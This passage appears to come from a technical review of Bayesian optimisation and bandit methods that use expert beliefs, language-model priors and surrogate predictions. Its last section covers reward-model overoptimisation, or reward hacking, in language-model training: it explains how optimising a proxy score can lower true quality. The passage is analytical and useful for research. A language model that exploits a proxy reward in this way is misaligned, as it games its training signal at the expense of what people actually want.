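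(largest π / smallest π)^(β/n)

times the bound for ordinary search. This factor approaches 1, so a wrong belief does no lasting harm. But if the chemist's belief varies by a factor of 1,000 between designs, the bound is 63 times the ordinary one after five tests and still twice as high after 30. The narrowest beliefs in the paper's own experiments vary by a factor of at least a trillion, for which the bound is still about 16 times the ordinary one after 100 tests.

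The experimental results were much better than this bound. Hvarfner and colleagues used the Branin function and two simulated tuning tasks, with 100 tests per search. Their "strong" beliefs were narrow peaks close to the best design, the "weak" ones were ten times as wide, and the "wrong" ones were narrow peaks at the worst design. With strong and weak beliefs, regret was up to ten times lower than in an ordinary search that also tried the belief's peak at the start. With wrong beliefs, the search recovered to about the same regret as ordinary search within its 100 tests, but a chemist with 30 runs would have fewer tests in which to recover.

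In an image-classification task, a search guided by a belief about where the best settings lay needed four tests to exceed the accuracy that ordinary search reached in 50. The belief was probably a good one, because it was centred on published default settings that came from other people's earlier tuning.

### How accurate the expert has to be

Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, varied the quality of the belief more finely. They simulated experts by adding a smooth random error to the true objective, then asked each expert 100 questions about which of two designs had the higher value. The experts' accuracy ranged from 90% down to 50%, which is chance level. If an expert's belief and the objective are jointly normal, 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between them, and 80% to about 0.81.

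A neural network learned the shape of the expert's belief from the expert's answers and shared most of its layers with the model of the objective. The weight of those answers in training fell from 50% at the first test to about 7% at the fiftieth.

On four functions with one to ten inputs, an expert with 50% accuracy made the search worse than ordinary search. With experts of at least 60% accuracy, the search was at least as good as ordinary search after 50 tests, and the experts helped most in the early stages. The benefit depended heavily on the function, as an expert with 80% accuracy made the search 25 times as fast on one function and no faster on another.

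Huang and colleagues also recruited eight students, who studied plots of three functions for two minutes each and then answered 25 comparison questions from memory. Average accuracy on the three functions was between 70% and 76.5%, and individual scores ranged from 52% to 88%. The students' answers sped up the search considerably. But the students had seen the true objective, so their errors came from imperfect memory. A chemist with a mistaken theory of a reaction might make errors that are harder to correct.

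Even an expert who knows the answer can make a search worse if the optimiser uses the advice badly. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) studied automated laboratories that don't wait for human input. At each step, three comparisons from a simulated expert arrived with 10% probability. The expert always preferred the design closer to the true optimum. The optimiser learned a preference score from these comparisons and added it to the acquisition score with a fixed weight of 1.

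This occasional feedback improved the search on all four test functions when a Gaussian process modelled the objective, but made it worse on the six-input Hartmann function when a neural network was used instead. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the worse result to the preference score's fixed weight, and suggest lowering the weight as test results accumulate. Distance from the optimum is also an imperfect guide to value on a function with several peaks, so a preference score with a fixed weight can keep distorting the ranking of good designs.

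When a simulated expert's preferences conflicted with the objective, the search moved towards the designs the expert preferred. More frequent feedback strengthened this effect. The effect is useful if the expert cares about something the objective leaves out, such as how easy a molecule is to make, but harmful if the expert is wrong.

### Guarantees for human advice

Several methods have a "no harm" guarantee against bad advice, which often applies only in the long run. In *Looping in the Human* (Adachi and colleagues, 2024), the search eventually converges to ordinary Bayesian optimisation even if the advice is hostile. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) defines no harm in the same way and achieves it with a schedule that gradually reduces the expert's influence.

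Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, let the test results limit the expert's influence instead. Their expert only accepts or rejects proposed designs, and the algorithm learns to predict the answers. Each round has these steps:

1. **Two candidates.** The ordinary candidate has the highest upper confidence bound. The advised candidate has the highest bound after a penalty for designs that the expert would probably reject.
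2. **The plausibility check.** The upper bound of the advised candidate must be at least as high as the lower bound of every other design. Otherwise it almost certainly isn't the best.
3. **The uncertainty check.** The advised candidate's standard deviation must be at least 1/η of the ordinary candidate's, so that testing it would provide enough information. Xu and colleagues recommend η = 3.
4. **The choice.** If the advised candidate fails either check, the optimiser tests the ordinary one. If it passes both and the expert's answer is hard to predict, the optimiser asks the expert. A rejection leads to a new proposal without using up a test. If the answer is already predictable, the optimiser tests the advised candidate without asking.

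Suppose an expert favours a recipe with a predicted yield of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the confidence bounds lie two standard deviations either side of the prediction, the recipe's upper bound is 60%. It passes the plausibility check if the highest lower bound of any other recipe is 55%. If tests of similar recipes then reduce its standard deviation to 2 points without changing the prediction, its upper bound drops to 54% and it fails the check, however strongly the expert prefers it.

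If the confidence bounds are valid, the two checks together ensure that an advised design falls short of the best one by at most 2(1 + η) times the half-width of the advised design's confidence interval, which is eight times the half-width when η = 3. For an ordinary upper-confidence-bound test, the limit is twice the half-width. The intervals narrow as tests accumulate, so bad advice can cause less and less regret.

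Xu and colleagues proved that cumulative regret grows no faster than the known bound for ordinary search, whatever the expert answers. The guarantee covers only the rate of growth, so hostile advice can still multiply the regret by a constant. With a larger η, a good expert helps more, but this constant is also larger. The result is consistent with Cheung and Lyu's theorem about past data, which rules out improvements by a factor that grows with the length of the search, but not a constant-factor gain that comes with the risk of a constant-factor loss.

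Their other guarantee is that the share of rounds that need an answer from the expert approaches zero. Each answer makes the expert's other answers easier to predict, and the optimiser stops asking about designs where the prediction is precise enough.

However, the formula is not very informative for short searches. For two inputs and the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, the bound on the number of questions grows as (log T)⁹, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, this is about 36 million before any constants. Battery-design experiments with human experts provide stronger practical evidence. Xu and colleagues report that their method converged faster than existing methods in these experiments and was robust to inaccurate answers.

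### Beliefs from language models

A language model can also supply a belief about where to search. Samani and Atkeson (2026) call a model in this role a "search shaper" in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*. They report that few studies have yet adjusted how much a system relies on a language model based on the model's track record, but that the existing comparisons suggest doing so can help.

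Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, consult the language model only once, before the search. It reads a description of the task, which may include an expert's comments, and writes a structured list of beliefs, such as "moderate learning rates work best with moderate tree depths". A fixed program converts the list into a belief π(x) between 0 and 1 and a trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9. The method, HapBO, then multiplies each acquisition score by

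(1 − α) + α · π(x)

This multiplier is never below 0.1, so the belief can't rule out any part of the space. In most experiments α was 0.325, which keeps the multiplier between 0.675 and 1. The hot recipe in the earlier example, with π = 0.1 against 1 for the favourite, would have a multiplier of 0.71 from the first test. The method of Hvarfner and colleagues reaches this value only at the twentieth test. Such a small adjustment can still affect the search early, when many candidates have similar acquisition scores.

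Unlike a scheduled belief, this one never fades. For noise-free tests with expected improvement and a fixed kernel, Giroux and colleagues proved that it raises the regret bound by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α · (1 − π(x*)))

where x* is the best design. A belief that gives x* the top score costs nothing, however wrong it is elsewhere. If π(x*) is 0, the factor is 1.48 for α = 0.325 and 10 for α = 0.9. With noisy tests and the upper confidence bound, there is an additional term that can grow with every test, so the protection is weaker.

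On 40 tasks of tuning machine-learning models, HapBO ended with an average regret of 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for the same search without a belief. About 70% of this improvement came from tuning random forests, one of five types of model. HapBO brought no gain for logistic regression or XGBoost, where ordinary search was already close to the best value.

### Good, weak and hostile beliefs

Giroux and colleagues then controlled the quality of the belief on four test functions with 6 to 15 inputs. They altered each function until its correlation with the true objective was about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and gave the altered formula to the language model as an expert's opinion. They also moved the optima so that the model could not recall the answers.

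HapBO had the lowest average regret at all three levels. The other methods that used beliefs, except LLAMBO, also beat search without them. LLAMBO relies on a language model to propose and evaluate candidates throughout the search, and it did well only at r = 0.9. The advantage shrank as the correlation fell, but some of it remained at r = 0.1. This is consistent with the example with 1,000 candidates, where even a weak positive correlation improved the choice of tests. The altered functions also belonged to the same families as the true ones, so they may have shared useful features that the correlation does not measure.

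A belief with a correlation of 0.1 is weak but not misleading. Giroux and colleagues also tested a misleading belief on the 40 tuning tasks by centring it on the worst known settings, and they gave every method the same misleading description. HapBO fell behind at first, then recovered better than every other method that used the belief except BORA. BORA may have recovered well because it also consults a language model during the search and can get new advice after bad results. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading belief can still make HapBO perform worse than ordinary search when few tests are available.

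They also compared HapBO's multiplier with the fading multiplier of Hvarfner and colleagues, using the same beliefs. The two ended with equal regret when the beliefs were good, but HapBO's was more robust when the beliefs were mediocre or misleading.

### Subtracting the belief from the data

HapBO's belief affects which candidate the optimiser picks but not the model's predictions. *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) puts the belief into the predictions, where test results can correct it. A language model, prompted to play several expert roles, scores every candidate on each objective from 0 to 1 and outputs a confidence level. CALIPER combines these scores into one belief, subtracts it from the test results, and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. It then predicts how an untested design will perform by adding the predicted difference back to the belief.

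Suppose the language model gives a molecule a score of 0.8 and the test result is 0.5, a difference of −0.3. A similar molecule has a score of 0.7, and the differences for the two molecules each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If the test is noise-free, the predicted difference for the second molecule is 0.8 × −0.3 = −0.24, so its predicted value is 0.46. One result can therefore correct a smooth bias across a group of similar designs, but it barely changes the prediction for a very different molecule.

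CALIPER also uses a gate to set how much of the belief to subtract. For each objective, the gate compares three options: use the belief and ignore stated confidence, weight the belief by confidence, or drop the belief. It calculates how probable the past results would be under each option and gives more weight to the options that fit them better. Each expert role also has a separate reputation score, which rises after accurate predictions and falls after poor ones.

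The formula averages the evidence over the tests instead of adding it up, so the gate responds only weakly to evidence for dropping a belief. Suppose each of 16 results is 1.65 times as probable under dropping the belief as under either of the other options. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule would favour dropping it over either alternative by about 3,000 to 1, but the gate gives that option a weight of only 39%. Low reputation scores can reduce the belief's influence further.

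Chen and colleagues tested CALIPER on three sets of 100 to 150 molecules. Each search optimised both drug-likeness and a measured property such as solubility. The table gives the hypervolume, averaged over five runs. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible score pairs the tested molecules match or beat, so higher is better. All three searches used the same acquisition function.

| Measured property | No belief | Fixed belief | CALIPER |
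|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (ESOL) | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| Attraction to water (FreeSolv) | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.931 |

CALIPER's gains on solubility and lipophilicity are smaller than the standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is on FreeSolv, where using a fixed belief hurt the search and using CALIPER did not. CALIPER could not have beaten the search that used no belief, because that search had already found the best possible set of molecules.

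In a simulated test where every expert was misleading, Chen and colleagues used the reputation scores without the final version of the gate. Search without a belief reached 0.436, search with a fixed belief 0.392, and search with reputation scores 0.426, so the scores removed about three quarters of the harm caused by the fixed belief. When all the experts were useful, search with reputation scores reached 0.481 and search with a fixed belief 0.479.

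### Whether confident beliefs are more accurate

On the solubility data, Chen and colleagues found that the language model's errors tended to be larger when it stated higher confidence, which made its confidence a poor guide to which beliefs an optimiser should discount. In an earlier version of their method, weighting beliefs by stated confidence gave slightly worse results than ignoring confidence for solubility and lipophilicity, and better results for FreeSolv. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and they give little reason to trust stated confidence.

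Using a larger language model did not solve the problem either. On lipophilicity, every model Chen and colleagues tried scored the molecules too low on average. The smallest average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24, from a group of experts created by prompting Qwen3.6-Flash in different ways. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had average errors of 0.32 and 0.37.

HapBO's trust level combines stated confidence with the origin of each belief. A statement from the user gets full weight, the language model's knowledge of the field 0.65, and its default assumptions 0.40. One experiment supports giving more weight to human knowledge. The task was to find where to stimulate a rat's brain to move a particular muscle. The language model's own belief did not improve the search, but when Giroux and colleagues added a single sentence from a human expert, the search matched the final result of ordinary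 search with less than half as many tests.

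## Correcting predictions with true measurements at the same points

CALIPER can correct a language model's belief because the belief includes a score for every tested design, so each true result can be compared with a prediction. A searcher with these pairs of predictions and results can measure a source's error instead of assuming a limit on it, and can then benefit even from a badly biased source.

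### Correcting an average

The simplest version uses a control variate, a second quantity that varies along with the one being estimated and whose average the searcher already knows. Suppose the chemist wants to know the average yield of one recipe over all the batches of raw material her supplier delivers. A program predicts the yield from a quick analysis of each batch. She has run the recipe on four batches and has predictions for these and for 1,000 others.

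| Batch | Predicted yield (%) | True yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 55 |
| 2 | 80 | 62 |
| 3 | 90 | 65 |
| 4 | 80 | 58 |
| Average of the four | 80 | 60 |
| Average of the other 1,000 | 70 | Not measured |

The program is 20 points too high on average, but its predictions still show that the four batches were better than usual. Among them, 10 extra points of predicted yield went with about 5 extra points of true yield, a slope of 0.5. The corrected estimate is therefore

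60 − 0.5 × (80 − 70) = 55

If the program added another 30 points to every prediction, the 80 and 70 would become 110 and 100. The difference would still be 10, so the estimate would still be 55. Reversing the predictions would not change the estimate either. If the program predicted 30, 20, 10 and 20 for the four batches and 30 on average for the rest, the slope would be −0.5 and the estimate would again be 55.

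With the best slope and a very large pool of predictions, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r². At r = 0.8, this leaves 36% of the variance, so four corrected results are as informative as about 11 uncorrected ones. At r = 0.5, 75% of the variance remains.

The chemist also has to estimate the slope from the same few pairs. For n pairs of normally distributed values, estimating the slope multiplies the variance by (n − 2) / (n − 3). With four pairs the factor is 2, so the correction makes the estimate worse unless the correlation r is above 0.71. With 30 pairs, the correction improves the estimate once r is above about 0.19.

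### Many arms

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* applies this correction to each arm of a bandit problem. Its policy, MLA-UCB, estimates an arm's average reward as

average true reward − λ · (average prediction in the arm's tests − average prediction in the offline pool)

Here λ is the slope multiplied by N / (n + N), where N is the number of predictions in the pool and n is the number of tests, so a smaller pool gives a smaller correction. The policy then chooses arms as UCB does, but with confidence intervals that narrow as the predictions become more informative.

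The relevant correlation is between the predicted and true rewards of individual customers offered the same product, so the predictions can help even if they rank the products wrongly. In one simulation with five arms, the best arm had the lowest average prediction, but regret still fell roughly in proportion to r².

Predictions can also help when they contain no information about the ranking. In another experiment, MLA-UCB chose between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for batches of exam questions. The "prediction" was the share of the batch that a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered correctly. This share is the same whichever model the policy chooses, but it shows whether the batch is hard, so the policy can allow for that when it judges the chosen model's score. The average r² was only 0.146, and regret fell by about that proportion.

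For jointly normal rewards and small gaps between arms, the leading term of the regret bound is multiplied by 1 − r². A matching lower bound shows that no policy that performs reasonably on every problem can do better in the long run. The result requires the offline predictions to come from the same population as the new customers. If the customers have changed, the average offline prediction is wrong for them and the correction introduces bias.

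### From arms to a space of designs

A chemist who can vary temperature continuously will rarely test the same recipe twice, so she cannot compute a separate average for each one. Chen and Tong (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions*, use a Gaussian process to carry the correction from tested designs to similar ones. The correlation r now describes how closely the objective and the predictions rise and fall together across designs. Their method, PA-GP-UCB, works as follows:

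1. **Offline sweep.** Before the first true test, the predictor scores a grid of designs, several times each if its output is noisy.
2. **Joint model.** A Gaussian process describes the objective and the predictor's output together. The covariance between the two is the similarity of the designs multiplied by r, as in the simplest multi-fidelity model, and the user supplies r.
3. **Paired tests.** Each true test comes with a new prediction for the same design, which costs practically nothing.
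4. **Correction.** The method estimates the predictor's output at every design twice, once from the pairs alone and once from the pairs and the sweep. It uses the difference to correct its estimate of the true value.
5. **Choice.** The next test goes to the design with the highest upper confidence bound after the correction.

For any design, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the true value, estimated from the pairs alone. Let m and s be the same quantities for the predictor's output, and let m_all and s_all be their values once the model includes the sweep. The correlation between the two quantities, given the pairs, is r_t. Then

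corrected estimate = μ − (r_t · σ / s) · (m − m_all)

corrected variance = σ² · [1 − r_t² · (1 − s_all² / s²)]

Suppose the pairs give estimates of 50% for an untested recipe's true yield and 60% for the program's prediction of it, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sweep then shows that the program's prediction is about 65%. If r_t is 0.8, the corrected estimate of the true yield is 50 − 0.8 × (60 − 65) = 54%. If the sweep also cuts the variance of the program's prediction to a tenth of its earlier value, the standard deviation of the true yield drops from 5 to about 3.3 points.

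A constant shift is harmless if the chemist knows it and subtracts it first. The model is built for quantities that both average zero, so an uncorrected shift may be treated as high predictions and raise the estimates for untested recipes. A reversed correlation does no harm either if she enters r as −0.8 instead of 0.8. The correction then changes sign, but the variance stays the same because it depends on r².

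Entering r with the wrong sign is more serious. In Chen and Tong's formulas, r_t depends on the initial r, the noise levels and the test locations, but not on the test results. Disappointing results would change the estimates near the tested recipes, but the method would keep applying the wrong correction elsewhere until someone re-estimated r.

### Predictions reversed in one region

The relation between predictions and truth can also vary with the input. Chen and Tong tested this on random smooth functions of one input between 0 and 1. The predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with the objective, except between 0.4 and 0.6, where they reversed the sign of the predictions. After a sweep with 1,000 predictions at each of 1,000 grid points, each search had 200 true measurements.

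The experiments compared PA-GP-UCB with two naive methods that add predictions to the model of the objective without correcting their bias. The naive methods had low regret at first because the predictions were right in most places. But their estimates stayed biased towards the region the predictor favoured, and they never found the true optimum. If a model treats a million predictions as evidence about the objective, 200 true results can hardly outweigh them. PA-GP-UCB moved its tests to the true optimum and had lower regret.

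Chen and Tong say the method succeeds because it estimates the local correlation from the paired results. Their formulas suggest a simpler explanation. Near a tested design, the pairs already show the predictor's output, so m and m_all are almost equal, the correction is close to zero, and the estimate depends mainly on the true results.

This protection works only near designs the search has already tested. Suppose the best design has a true value of 2, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the predictor's reversed output is −1.6. With no tests nearby, the model's estimate of the true value is 0.8 × −1.6 = −1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true value is more than five standard deviations above that estimate, so the search could go a long time without testing this design. With a single input, tests just outside the reversed region soon provide information about designs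 inside it, but with ten inputs a search could more easily miss such a region.

### What the guarantee covers

Chen and Tong proved that, with high probability, the cumulative regret of PA-GP-UCB over T tests is at most

√(C · β · T · [1 − (1 − R) · r²] · γ) + π²/6

Here β is the square of the weight that the acquisition function puts on uncertainty, and γ is the most information that T true tests could give about the objective. The offline ratio R is an upper limit on s_all² / s² that must hold for every design and every round. The bound for ordinary search omits the expression in square brackets and uses a different constant, C₀, instead of C.

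With r = 0.8 and R = 0.1, the bracket multiplies the bound by √(1 − 0.9 × 0.64), or about 0.65. This looks like a 35% improvement, but C is larger than C₀:

C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/v), with v = (η² + r² · η_p²) / (1 − r²)

C₀ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/η²)

η and η_p are the standard deviations of the noise in the true tests and the predictions, respectively. The constant grows because the proof also has to bound the part of the objective that the predictions do not explain. Measuring this part with a pair of readings is noisier than measuring the whole objective with a true test. With equal noise in both sources and r = 0.8, the noise variance is 4.6 times as large.

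The new bound is lower than the ordinary one only if R is below

R* = (C₀ / C − (1 − r²)) / r²

The table gives the threshold for three noise levels, on a scale where the objective has a standard deviation of 1.

| Noise (standard deviation) in both sources | Effect of the bracket | Effect of the larger constant | New bound / ordinary bound | Threshold R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 1.22 | −0.12 |
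| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

When the noise is as large as the variation in the objective, R* is negative. Since R can't be negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, however thorough the sweep is. With a noise level of 0.1, the sweep only has to halve the variance of the predictor's output for the guarantee to hold.

A smaller upper bound on regret does not imply smaller regret either. Chen and Tong state that ordinary search has strictly larger regret whenever R is below R*, but their proof compares only upper bounds. In their experiments, PA-GP-UCB saved more regret when the true tests were noisier, although R* falls as the noise grows, so the bounds are a poor guide to how much the method helps.

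Keeping R low everywhere also takes more predictions as tests accumulate. The pairs alone then determine the predictor's output near the tested designs, so the sweep has to be even more precise to reduce the remaining variance there. The proof requires on the order of T / R predictions per grid point, which is 2,000 for 200 tests and R = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The grid must also become finer, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Chen and Tong call these conditions very conservative. The theorem also assumes that the joint model and its r are correct, so it doesn't cover the experiment with reversed predictions.

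### Tests on functions and gym visits

On random functions of one input, PA-GP-UCB had lower average regret than ordinary search at correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with larger gains at higher correlations. It did better even when the sweep was a single prediction. One prediction gives little information about a whole function, so most of that gain probably came from the predictions paired with the true tests.

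Chen and Tong then used data from a field study of 54 programmes that encouraged people to visit a gym, with methods such as reminders and small payments. The true objective was each programme's average number of visits. Each test returned the recorded average with a little noise added, so no new people took part. The predictions came from a regression model fitted to half of the programmes and had a correlation of 0.66 with the true averages. Over 200 tests, PA-GP-UCB had much lower regret than ordinary search.

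In a second version, they placed the programmes on a two-dimensional map according to the wording of their descriptions, and fitted a smooth surface to the 54 averages. The search looked for the highest point on this surface, so most of its "true" values were interpolations. OpenAI's language model o4-mini predicted the visits for each programme from its description. It received 4 or 12 programmes with their results as examples, or only the minimum, maximum and mean over the whole study.

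All three sets of predictions correlated at about 0.8 with the surface and led to lower regret than ordinary search. Using twelve examples worked better than using four, but using none worked best. Most of the programmes closest to the best point involved payments, including the two with higher incentives.

Two things may have inflated this gain. Ordinary search was easy to beat, because its regret grew almost in a straight line, which means it barely learned which programmes were good. o4-mini's training data may also have included the results of the field study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2021. A language model might predict much less well for a new kind of programme.

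### Correcting the noise in a single test

A second measurement can help even if its average has no relation to the objective. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandits with Paired Auxiliary Observations*, give the example of a reaction that provides both a yield and an inexpensive colour reading. An impure batch of raw material might lower the yield and darken the colour in the same run. If the colour is darker than usual for that recipe, the chemist can adjust the yield upwards. Their method, AI-GPB, calculates

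corrected result = true result − λ · (second reading − its usual value for that design)

The method learns λ from the paired readings of all designs tested so far, and fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the corrected results. Here r is the correlation between the random errors in the same test. Chen and Tong's method assumes these errors are independent and uses the correlation across designs instead.

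Huang and colleagues ran searches of 1,000 tests on four functions of two inputs. They chose the shape of the second quantity without regard to the objective. The table shows how much the correction reduced cumulative regret, averaged over 20 runs.

| Function | r² = 0.25 | r² = 0.5 | r² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 9% | 18% | 51% |
| Branin | 9% | 18% | 40% |
| Rosenbrock | 14% | 24% | 41% |
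| Six-hump camel | 7% | 21% | 35% |

These tests were very noisy, which gave the method a lot of error to remove. A chemist with precise yield measurements would gain little.

The method also requires the usual second reading for every design, which Huang and colleagues estimated from 16,384 earlier readings at 1,024 points. If the estimate is off by 3 units for some recipe and λ is 0.5, the corrected yield is biased by 1.5 points, however many times the chemist repeats the run. When the estimate came from only 16 points, the improvement on Ackley at r² = 0.8 shrank from 51% to 11%. On Branin, though, 16 points gave lower regret than 1,024, so a more accurate estimate did not always lead to a better search.

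### When true results are missing for some predictions

The methods above obtain a true result in every round. In Lee and Kosorok (2026), *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, the searcher first sees a proxy signal and then decides whether to pay for the true result. Measuring only the most interesting cases would normally distort the averages. Lee and Kosorok avoid this by measuring with a known probability and dividing the observed error by it:

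estimate = prediction + (true result − prediction) / probability of measuring

If there is no measurement, the estimate is the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 50, the true result would be 54 and the probability of measuring it is 25%. The estimate is then 50 + 4 / 0.25 = 66 a quarter of the time and 50 otherwise, which averages 54. The estimate is right on average however biased the prediction is, but a low probability of measuring makes it noisy. The method therefore measures more often when the result would help choose between policies and when the proxy signal leaves a lot of uncertainty.

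Seeing the signal before deciding whether to measure can greatly reduce regret. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the true result distinguishes between two actions only in some rounds. The signal identifies those rounds but doesn't show which action is better. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, one in 100 is informative, and the budget covers ten measurements. By the paper's formula, a searcher who must decide whether to measure before seeing the signal has an expected regret of at least 45 in the worse of two cases. A searcher who waits for the first informative round and measures there can have an expected regret of about 0.5.

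In other problems, a prediction may never get a matching true result. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that send each query to one of several language models. The system sees the true reward only for the model it used, but has predicted rewards for some of the others. It estimates the bias of those predictions by comparing them with the estimates of its own reward model, which may also be wrong.

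Sridhar and colleagues found that pooling the corrected predictions with true rewards speeds up learning when the predictions are good. But their regret bound for this method includes a term that grows with the remaining prediction error and can cancel the gain. They therefore propose a second method that also fits a model to true rewards alone and learns how much weight to give each of the two models. Its regret bound matches that of the better model, up to some overhead.

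Correcting a bias without any true results can make a signal worse. Language models that judge answers often favour long ones, and researchers may try to remove the effect of length from the scores. In simulations, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this correction backfires if the supposed source of bias is too strongly correlated with real quality. The correction stopped helping at a correlation of 0.50 in the baseline simulation, 0.22 for a weakly biased judge and 0.60 for a strongly biased one. The paper uses 40 labelled examples to decide whether to apply the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also considers human-labelled examples essential for correcting a judge. Even with these examples, the corrected scores give a more precise estimate than human labels alone only under conditions that depend on the judge's error rates.

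## Reward models in language-model training

Developers want language models to give answers that people prefer, but they can't ask people about every answer a model produces in training. So they collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model that predicts them, and use its score as the proxy signal. The true objective is how good people would find the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure in training where another AI model judges the answers or a program checks them, for example by running tests on code.

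To fit a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 73% when A scores 1 point higher and 88% when A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

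Developers then optimise the score in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, by making high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers often maximise

average score − w · KL

where w is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which grows as the two models' answers diverge. Best-of-n sampling also changes the distribution of answers, by a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

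Most of the searches described so far produced a true result every few steps, which could reveal a bad signal. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often runs for hundreds of steps against a fixed reward model with no new human judgements. This resembles the case of the molecule generators that raised a predictor's score without improving the control scores.

### A large model in place of people

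In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to the true objective when a proxy reward model's score is optimised. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the proxy scores and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

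The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The starting model has a score of 0. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score reaches its maximum of α² / (4β) at d = α / (2β). The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

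| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, then declines slowly as n increases because d grows only with the square root of ln n. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5 and falls back to zero by d = 12.2. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model before its gold score peaked.

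Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

With larger proxy models and more labels, gold scores were higher and declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693, while four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684 and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same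 KL.

The proxy can favour wrong answers, as it did when the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was the correct one, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's, so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

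### When a decline is to be expected

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a theoretical analysis in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. When the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the example with 1,000 candidates, they make the proxy overstate the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something else must cause the decline they observed.

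One possible cause is heavy-tailed error. An error has a heavy tail if very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the true value of an answer is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two proxies each add an independent error with variance 3. One error is normal, and the other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. Both proxies have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value.

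| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

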